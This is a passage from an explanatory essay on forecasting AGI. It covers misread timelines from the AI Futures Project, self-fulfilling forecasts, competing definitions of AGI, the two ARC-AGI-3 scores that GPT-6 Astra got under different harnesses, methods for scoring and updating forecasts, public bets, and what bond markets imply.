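Journalists covering those revisions often measured them from the wrong year. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline", and Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* called 2027 the "central estimate" of *AI 2027*. But 2027 was the scenario's most likely year, not Kokotajlo's median, and Astral Codex Ten explained that the team kept it partly because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland told AXRP that nearly everyone on the team thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, or close to it.

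Several newspaper articles also mistook results with Lifland's settings, which the new model's website showed by default, for Kokotajlo's view. The AI Futures Project has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

The constant-chance example shows why a mode is so uninformative. When the yearly chance is constant, the first year is always the most likely, because AGI can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived before. Both forecasters' most likely year is therefore 2027, even though the slower one gives it just a 3.0% chance. A journalist who asked both of them for their most likely year would conclude that they agreed.

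If 2027 passes without AGI, the scenario "AI 2027" will have been wrong about the year. How much that counts against Kokotajlo depends on the probability he gave to 2027, which the title doesn't include.

### Forecasts that change the date

A forecast of AGI can hasten or delay AGI by influencing the people who build AI, whereas an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse has no effect on the moon.

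Forecasting an early date for AGI can attract investment. According to UA.News, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it joined the stock market in November 2026. Nobody has shown how much of that depended on forecasts of AGI, since the company also had fast-growing revenue. The effect of such forecasts on when AGI arrives could still be considerable. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model, expecting slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff was enough to delay one milestone by about a year. A forecast that changed investment by a similar amount could shift AGI's arrival by about as much.

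An early date can also cause alarm, and forecasters sometimes intend this. Lifland and colleagues wrote that if a SAR is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. If companies believe the forecast and follow this advice, the SAR won't arrive in 2027, and the forecast will look like a false alarm.

In some cases no single published number can be right. Suppose companies will pause if a trusted forecaster gives a SAR in 2027 at least a 50% chance, and that pausing would cut the real chance from 60% to 20%. If the forecaster says 60%, the companies pause and the chance falls to 20%, but if the forecaster says 20%, they carry on and it stays at 60%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both numbers, 60% if the companies don't pause and 20% if they do. This is a good reason for the AI Futures Project to attach "no slowdown" to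 its forecast, even though the condition makes the forecast harder to score.

The two effects can also follow one another. An early forecast may draw in money for chips and then, as AI improves, persuade governments to restrict how companies use the chips. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the risk. Those choices also affect when AGI arrives, so a probability of AGI by 2030 is partly a guess about what companies and governments will decide, and some of them will have read the forecast.

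### Are these forecasts unfalsifiable?

AGI forecasts are often called unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could show them to be wrong. This is true of some claims about AGI. The AI Futures Project says that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built and might be built soon". No number of years without AGI could contradict "eventually", and "might" allows for any outcome. The statement can be a sensible reason to prepare, but nobody can test it by waiting. Building AGI would refute the opposite claim, that AGI is impossible, but no amount of waiting could prove that claim.

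We also can't observe, even in principle, when a SAR would have arrived if companies hadn't slowed down, although we can look for indirect evidence. And no outcome can show that the right probability of AGI by 2030 was 30% rather than 40%, because both allow for either result. This is true of every probability for a one-off event, including a candidate's chance of winning the next election, but people don't usually dismiss election forecasts for that reason. They check the forecaster's record on other elections, and AGI has no equivalent.

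Most of the forecasts are slow to test, but Kokotajlo's is risky because it leaves so little probability for later dates. In August 2026 he was 90% confident that the AC would arrive by April 2030, provided that only technical limits slowed AI development. If that condition holds and no AC has arrived by then, a rival who gave that outcome a 90% chance, against Kokotajlo's 10%, will be ahead by 9 to 1. A lead that large takes nearly eleven years in the constant-chance example.

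If AGI doesn't arrive, later forecasts take much longer to fail. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 as its median date, so the absence of AGI in 2035 would hardly count against it. Late forecasts are therefore at least as open to the charge of unfalsifiability as early ones, although the arrival of AGI in the next year or two would be strong evidence against the late forecasts.

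Other forecasts are untestable only because of how people word them. Zvi writes that it would be "surprising to me but not shocking" if, without a "substantial deliberate slowdown", there were still nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He doesn't say what probability "surprising" stands for or what would count as close. He could give a number and name a test that the system would have to pass. He would also need to define the slowdown. Forecasters need to define "AGI" too, since people could otherwise argue about whether it has arrived. These fixes are easy, but forecasters have to make them before the deadline, while nobody knows which wording will favour them.

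## Would people agree that AGI had arrived?

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, how long it would be before an AI could do Huang's job, meaning start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think it's now," and added, "I think we've achieved AGI," according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*.

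Huang's explanation narrowed the claim considerably. Fridman hadn't required the company to last, so Huang imagined an AI making a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents each to use before the company went out of business. He put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. If AGI means an AI that can really do Huang's job, then by his account it hasn't arrived.

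In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang again claimed that AGI had arrived, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would look back on Astra as the start of the AGI era. Gary Marcus objected that such a claim needs a clear definition of AGI and convincing evidence that the model meets it, according to UNIAN's Ukrainian article *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*.

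The headline of TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* compared Huang's announcement to a sales pitch for chips. Nvidia does have a lot at stake, since $89 billion of its $96 billion in revenue the previous quarter came from data centres. But we can't tell from Huang's motives whether Astra is AGI, and people disagreed with him before Astra existed. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasted Huang's March claim with recent research papers that said AGI had not been achieved and proposed new ways to measure it.

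### One model, two scores

OpenAI didn't call the model AGI in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It claimed that Astra "saturates" a test called ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, which makes the test, published that score the same day, along with a score of 62.7% for the same model.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the score also depends on how few actions they take, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get only 48% on the public set.

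The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and summarises a long game instead of cutting off its beginning.

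ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made far more difference to Astra's score than reasoning effort did. The two headline scores also used different effort levels, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra in the Provider Adapter still beat its best score in the Standard harness by 34 points.

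OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, leaving it with a record of its past moves but not the plan behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

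In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Astra's score is eight times as high, but the test looks much further from solved than it does from Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. Many people compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because OpenAI's own table lists those two scores together, with a footnote about the harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

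ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings its customers use. The higher score from those settings seems a fairer measure of what Astra can do, because they weren't designed for this test and human players also keep their memories.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Even a perfect score wouldn't make Astra AGI by that definition, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI, and it declined to call Astra AGI.

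### Is there a better way to set the bar?

Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about general AI. Each has a checklist, and a single system must meet every requirement on it. The assessments in the last column are rough because OpenAI's results for Astra don't include any of these tests.

| Question | Requirement | The strongest current models |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Unclear, since the contest no longer runs |
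| Weakly general AI | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what pronouns refer to | Probably pass |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Can reach the score, but may break the training rule |
| Weakly general AI | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Plausible |
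| General AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine | Unclear |
| General AI | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions | Probably fail |
| General AI | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in every subject | Probably pass |
| General AI | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | Probably pass |

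A checklist is easy to score while its items still make sense. These items date from around 2020, and some are now out of date. The SAT rule was meant to stop a system from memorising the exam, but companies now train models on so much of the internet that they may be unable to show they followed the rule. As a result, a model that can prove new theorems could fail the checklist on a technicality.

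The model car task depends on robotics. Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, thinks the field is approaching its "GPT-2 moment", a comparison with a 2019 language model that was promising but not yet very useful. If he is right, the task could keep the harder question open for years after AI has become better than people at all office work. A company could also build a robot specifically for the task and meet every requirement on the list with a system that can't do an office job.

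*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. They include mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing and long-term memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Neither got any points for storing new long-term memories.

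A model that was perfect at everything except memory could still score only 90%. Astra is much better than GPT-5 at mathematics, but its memory is harder to judge. A feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against counting such workarounds as memory. An employee with a good notebook can still be worse at a job than one who has learned from doing it, although the notebook may be enough for many tasks.

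In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI by performance instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th. They rated the chatbots of 2023 "Emerging", which means about equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

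Astra is well beyond Emerging in mathematics and cybersecurity, but that doesn't establish its general level. On ARC-AGI-3 it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but those humans were members of the public, and the scale uses skilled adults for comparison. Most of OpenAI's published scores don't compare Astra with a human percentile. Competent is a reasonable guess for its level on many office tasks, but that rating is hard to defend for whole jobs.

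### What OpenAI and Microsoft did with the word

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. For years, under OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest early backer, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. With so much money involved, the two companies had good reason to make the definition precise.

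Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2023 that AGI would mean AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. Profit is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how capable a system is. A company could earn that much by selling advertising next to a mediocre chatbot, and a brilliant system would never qualify if its maker gave it away. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would meet the threshold today. Benaich puts their combined annualised revenue at $105 billion by late summer 2026, before the cost of chips.

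In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel would still have needed to decide what counted as AGI. Although both companies had much to gain from settling whether AGI had arrived, they revised the deal again in April 2026 so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

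### Good at mathematics, bad at the office

An AI can do very well at one kind of work and much worse at another, so these definitions no longer seem to describe roughly the same machine. In one set of results, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. It was once natural to expect that a computer able to do research mathematics could also learn to update a customer database, because a person who can do the first can usually learn the second.

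The two percentages aren't on a common scale, since a benchmark's author can make it as hard as they like. A score of 41.4% doesn't mean that Astra can do 41.4% of office work. But Patel's experience points to a similar gap, since GPT-6 can't do his video editor's work.

Someone who thinks of AGI as a machine that can solve the hardest problems will therefore conclude from Astra that AGI has arrived, while someone who thinks of it as a machine that can take over an ordinary job will say that it hasn't. They may agree about everything Astra can do. More test results won't settle their disagreement unless results on office work catch up, which could happen quickly. Sol scored only 18.1% on AutomationBench, and Benaich expects AI to lose many of its current weaknesses as models and the software around them improve.

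### Who is moving the goalposts?

People who think AGI is here, or nearly here, often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by deciding, whenever AI passes a test, that the test never mattered. ARC Prize can seem to do this. ARC-AGI-3 is its third test, Astra has scored at least 95% on the first two, and the organisation is now working out what the next one should measure. It had also expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, and it now admits that they no longer do.

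Sceptics accused of moving the goalposts usually reply that a system can pass a test because the test was a poor stand-in for general intelligence, as chess was. This reply works when they can name something the test was supposed to indicate that the system still can't do. ARC Prize can point to messy, open-ended problems, and it had said in advance that a perfect score wouldn't be enough. The accusation is fair when a sceptic called a test decisive but drops it after AI passes, without naming anything the system lacks.

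Marcus has committed himself to predictions more than most. He forecast in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also has a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about whether AI will be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus wrote that no system had managed more than four of the tasks in 2025, and that perhaps none had managed any. Some of the tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, leave room for argument, but he can't replace them with harder ones now.

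Believers in AGI can change the standard for it too, by lowering it. Huang did this in March when he reduced the standard from running a successful company to having one hit app.

### How to score "AGI 2027"

Benaich and his colleagues end each annual State of AI Report with predictions for the next twelve months. The last of the nine entries in their *AI predictions for 2027* reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It includes no definition or criteria, as Lee (2026) complained in a Korean blog post, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

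The prediction "AGI 2027" breaks the State of AI Report's own rule that every prediction should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The report grades each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss, and the 69 graded so far include 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial is for a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, and "AGI 2027" has no specific condition to fail. The report once gave a partial with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", so it could easily grade "AGI 2027" generously too.

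Even the deadline is unclear. The next report will presumably come out in October 2027, more than two months before the year ends. If Huang is right, AGI arrived in 2026 or earlier, so it can't arrive in 2027.

A version that people could score might look like this:

- By 31 December 2027, one AI system, with settings that any customer can buy, must pass a test in at least 45 of 50 mainly non-physical occupations.
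- For each occupation, an independent organisation collects 20 real assignments from employers and keeps them secret until the test. Half of them take a professional a day. The other half run for four weeks, with instructions that change along the way.
- Professionals in the same field compare the AI's work with a median colleague's, without knowing which is which. The AI passes an occupation if they rate its work at least as good on half of the assignments.
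- The AI must cost no more than the colleague and get no more help than a new employee would.
- The organisation publishes its ruling by the end of March 2028. There are no partials, and if nobody runs the test, the prediction is a miss.

The test includes four-week assignments because a system without lasting memory could do well on short ones. It requires 45 occupations so that a system can't pass on mathematics and programming alone. The test would take at most 10,500 days of professional work (500 assignments of one day and 500 of 20 working days). At $600 a day, that is about $6 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

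Every number in the list is debatable. Using the 90th percentile instead of the median would make the prediction much less likely to come true, and Benaich may have meant a standard that is easier or harder to meet than either.

He also predicts that an autonomous AI team, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led research on AI models given equal time and computing power. This prediction is much closer to being scorable because two teams could try it, though it still needs a way to measure the result.

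### Does it matter whether people agree?

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to look for a threshold. They think no level of ability will have sudden effects on the world, because people need time to find uses for a technology, build products and change how they work. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was unmistakable once it had exploded. They think that if a company announced it had built AGI, by any definition, nobody would need to do anything differently the next day.

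Jensen Huang, who heads one of the world's most valuable companies, said in March 2026 and again in September that AGI had arrived, and most people went to work as usual. He doesn't expect AGI to abolish jobs, and he pointed out to Fridman that the number of radiologists had grown.

But Huang's announcements are poor evidence about what real AGI would do, because a false announcement would have no consequences either. A change can also be important even if it has no clear starting point. Children become adults gradually, but adults still differ from children, and the law sets an age of adulthood because courts and employers need one.

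The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a narrower threshold, most obviously the full automation of AI research, could have fairly sudden effects. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, before offices or hospitals have changed at all. It is uncertain whether the effects would be that sudden, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that automating AI research is a different event from AGI, with its own definition. In that case, forecasters should name that event and give a date for it, which they can do without agreement on what AGI means.

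## What can be tested before AGI arrives?

Someone who expects AGI by 2030 probably expects other things to happen first, such as AI handling month-long office projects. If those things don't happen on time, the forecaster should revise the forecast years before 2030. But the forecaster has to say beforehand which events matter and how much each would change the forecast, because otherwise they could easily decide later that a missed event was unimportant.

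The Forecasting Research Institute has tried collecting such events through interviews. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in risks from AI, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewees gave a probability for one distant outcome, then named earlier events that would change it and said by how much. The answers can be drawn as a conditional tree, which branches at each event and shows a new probability below it. The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to score. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how their forecast of the distant outcome would change if the event happened or didn't.

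The distant outcome in this study was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, but the same method would work for the date AGI arrives.

Bayes' rule gives the size of each change. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 30%. As an early indicator, she chooses AI completing four-week office assignments as well as a professional by the end of 2027. She thinks this is 60% likely if AGI is coming by 2030 and 10% likely if it isn't. The overall chance of seeing the indicator is then:

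(0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.25

That 0.25 includes 0.18 from cases in which AGI arrives by 2030. If she sees the indicator, her forecast should rise to 72% (0.18 ÷ 0.25). If she doesn't, it should fall to 16% (0.12 ÷ 0.75).

A useful indicator has to be reasonably likely as well as informative. An event that would raise a forecast to 99% is of little use if it has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. McCaslin and colleagues therefore scored each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. Their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, scored 6.3%. The best of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms scored only 0.3%. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the team's questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

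Even 6.3% is not much. An indicator for AGI by 2030 could be more informative because it would be much closer in time to the event. The invented indicator above would remove 28% of the uncertainty by a similar measure, though real indicators may remove less.

An indicator can help settle a dispute only if the two sides disagree about it. If one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening in 2027 and the other gives it 5%, the result favours the first by 10 to 1 if the event happens and the second by 1.9 to 1 if it doesn't. The 1.9 to 1 is about as much as three years without AGI favoured the slower forecaster in the earlier example.

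Such events may be hard to find, because people disagree about which events are informative. The superforecasters in the study cared most about actual harm from AI, while the experts cared more about what AI can do and whether its developers had aligned it with human aims. The samples were small, and people made some of the forecasts in under a minute. Nobody yet knows whether the participants will change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030.

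### Do forecasters change their minds by the right amount?

The forecaster with the office-work indicator has a 25% chance of raising her forecast by 42 points and a 75% chance of lowering it by 14, so her expected change is zero. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) use this property of sound forecasts in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* to build a test that doesn't require knowing the right forecast.

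The test compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a sound forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, because someone who keeps changing her mind should be learning something. In the office-work example, the forecaster's average squared change is 0.059 (0.25 × 0.42² + 0.75 × 0.14²). Her uncertainty starts at 0.21 and falls on average to 0.151, also a drop of 0.059.

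Now suppose that another forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 20% to 8%, then to 15%, then to 60%.

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 0.16 |
| 8% | 0.014 | 0.07 |
| 15% | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.203 | 0.24 |

He has changed his mind a lot, with squared changes that add up to 0.22, but his uncertainty has risen by 0.08 instead of falling.

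This doesn't show that the man who jumped to 60% did anything wrong. He may have received strong and surprising evidence, and the two quantities have to match only on average. The forecaster with the office-work indicator follows Bayes' rule exactly, yet if the indicator appears, she moves from 30% to 72%, a squared change of 0.18, while her uncertainty barely falls. If it doesn't appear, her uncertainty falls by more than her squared change, which balances the average.

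A single forecaster's path can count as proof of too much movement only if it is extremely erratic. If movement is measured as the sum of squared changes, a forecast that starts at 20% should average a total of 0.16 by the time the answer is known. The chance of a total of 3.2 or more is therefore at most 5%, since a higher chance would push the average above 0.16. To reach 3.2, a forecaster would have to swing between 20% and 80% about nine times. Augenblick and Rabin also show that no single path can prove that somebody moved too little.

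The test can find faults when it is applied to many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An AGI forecaster with both habits would move too much after each minor model release and too little after a breakthrough.

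The test can't be applied to most published AGI forecasts, because it requires a series of probabilities for one event by one date, and forecasters usually publish a median year. Augenblick and Rabin show that no similar limit applies to a changing estimate of a quantity, because judging whether a movement is large requires knowing the range of possible values. A forecaster who moves a median from 2027 to 2030 and back could be responding sensibly to evidence or reacting to noise.

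AGI forecasts also move together. Somebody who raises the chance of AGI by 2028 will normally raise the chance by 2030 too, and in November 2026 several forecasters changed their estimates in response to one METR report. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the simplest version of their test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 14 paths like the one in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute could collect enough data by repeatedly asking its panel the same questions on many subjects. Passing the test would not show that anyone's date was right. A forecaster who says 10% every month, whatever happens, has no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so they pass until the question is settled.

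### Paying people to predict each other

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question whose answer nobody will know for decades. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward them immediately. An organiser puts people with good forecasting records into two separate groups, and each person tries to predict the median answer of the other group. The closest predictions win prizes. If all of them expect the others to research the question and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

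Karger and colleagues tested whether people forecast as accurately when rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters as when rewarded for matching the truth. They asked 1,284 people ten questions about events less than four weeks away, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, a second competed to match the panel, and a third could win only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the lottery group. On a stricter measure that scored the whole range of each person's forecast, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

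So reciprocal scoring can get people to make an effort, at least when the answers are close and facts are easy to find, but it doesn't correct a mistake that both panels make. In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters and experts both thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad as soon as it did. Under reciprocal scoring, a superforecaster who thought the chance was 40% would have scored best by guessing the other panel's forecast, perhaps 2%, and could have won a prize for a bad forecast.

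The panels could also settle on an answer that requires no research. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century, who could all win by saying zero. They argue that this won't happen if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research. For AGI, the date from a well-known survey would be a tempting answer, and even a person who had done the research might give it because the other panel probably would.

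Inside information causes a similar problem, since it helps a forecaster only if the other panel has it too. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Sharing works for an obscure article, but not for the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Someone who had read the full version would score best by forecasting as if they had read only the public one.

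### Bets

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, have a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the winner chooses which charity receives it.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out a test much stricter than a casual chat with a machine. Three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with each of four participants, one computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four participants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Kurzweil and Kapor each appoint one member of the committee that runs the test, and those two choose a third.

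In 2002, Kurzweil bet Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing Test by 2029. Barnett (2020) put the question to forecasters on Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. A win would be weaker evidence of AGI than either man could have expected in 2002, because a machine can seem human in conversation and still be unable to do an office job. The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study expected the bet's result to remove only about 0.3% of their uncertainty about extinction.

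A bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage comes closer to testing for AGI. In December 2024, they agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that doing eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. If AI manages eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he puts his chance of winning above 91%. A few days later, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so their reputations are more at risk than their money.

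Some people avoid arguments about whether AGI has arrived by betting on an official statistic. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of an August 2026 bet on US economic output per person, adjusted for inflation. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter through 2033, this figure is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person win otherwise. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so the odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth.

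Under the bet's terms, a rebound from a recession doesn't count, because growth has to beat the previous peak. If the government includes AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of humans. MacAskill's side would still lose if AGI arrived in 2032 but took years to affect output that much.

The 20% is also hard to interpret because the believers would receive their money when it might matter less to them. For someone who stakes $10,000 to win $40,000, the bet is worth taking at any probability of explosive growth above 20% if money is equally useful either way. But if the boom makes this person so rich that an extra dollar is worth only a fifth as much, the winnings are worth the equivalent of $8,000, and the bet is worth taking only at a probability above 56%. People who think explosive growth is fairly likely could therefore sensibly refuse these odds.

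Bets are also patchy evidence because many people never make them. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that Marcus challenged Elon Musk to bet on AGI and others raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk didn't reply. Long bets also tie up money that could earn more elsewhere, which *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* lists as one of the problems with the site that hosts the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. The growth bet avoids this problem because nobody has to set money aside, but the winners will have to trust the losers to pay.

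A more basic problem with betting on extinction is that a believer who wins can't collect. The sceptic could instead pay first, and the believer would pay back more if people are still alive at the deadline. Suppose the believer gets $1,000 now and owes $2,000 in ten years. That is a loan at about 7% a year, and a believer who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate has no reason to accept it. But if many people expected the world to end and borrowed from banks to spend more now, interest rates should rise.

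### What interest rates can show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, make this argument for extinction and also for very fast growth. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have less reason still. Either expectation should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Economists often write the relationship as:

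r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer having something now to having it later, partly because they might not live to enjoy it. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and g is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. Growth of 11% would raise it to 12%, or to 23% if θ were 2. If growth stayed at 2% and θ at 1 but people saw a 5% chance of extinction each year, ρ would rise to 6% and the interest rate to 8%.

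When Chow and colleagues wrote, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Interest rates can therefore be used to test what investors believe, but they are evidence of when AGI will arrive only if investors know something about its timing.

Even if the formula is right, interest rates are a poor way to detect a moderate probability of AGI. Suppose investors are certain that growth will be 2% for ten years and 11% for the next 20. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, a 30-year bond should then pay about 9% a year instead of 3%. But if they think this has only a 20% chance of happening, and that growth will otherwise stay at 2%, the bond should pay about 3.6%. This is because a bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which people would value the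 money most, which are the ones without a boom. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident AGI will arrive soon, but investors could still give it a one-in-five chance.

Economists also dispute whether AGI would raise interest rates at all. Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a model in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Models like this allow for differences between people. If most of the gains go to shareholders, the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less, and so save more. Uncertainty about the future can also lead people to save more.

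The best recent evidence doesn't fit the simple version of the argument. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Interest rates on long-term bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. Under the simple formula, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction.

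Andrews and Farboodi can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Besides inequality, they consider whether AI might make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances, an idea Howard Kung and James Paron discuss in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Daniel Björkegren built on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), and his results make the puzzle harder. He found that rates fell when companies released models but kept the weights private, and rose when companies published the weights.

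Bond prices seem to react to AI news, which suggests that investors take it seriously. But if belief in AGI can push interest rates either up or down, economists can't infer much from the level of rates about when investors expect AGI until they agree on which model of that effect is right.

### What a testable forecast has to state

The forecaster in the first example could make her forecast much easier to test by publishing it like this:

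- **Milestone:** AI passes the test in 45 of 50 occupations proposed above for "AGI 2027".
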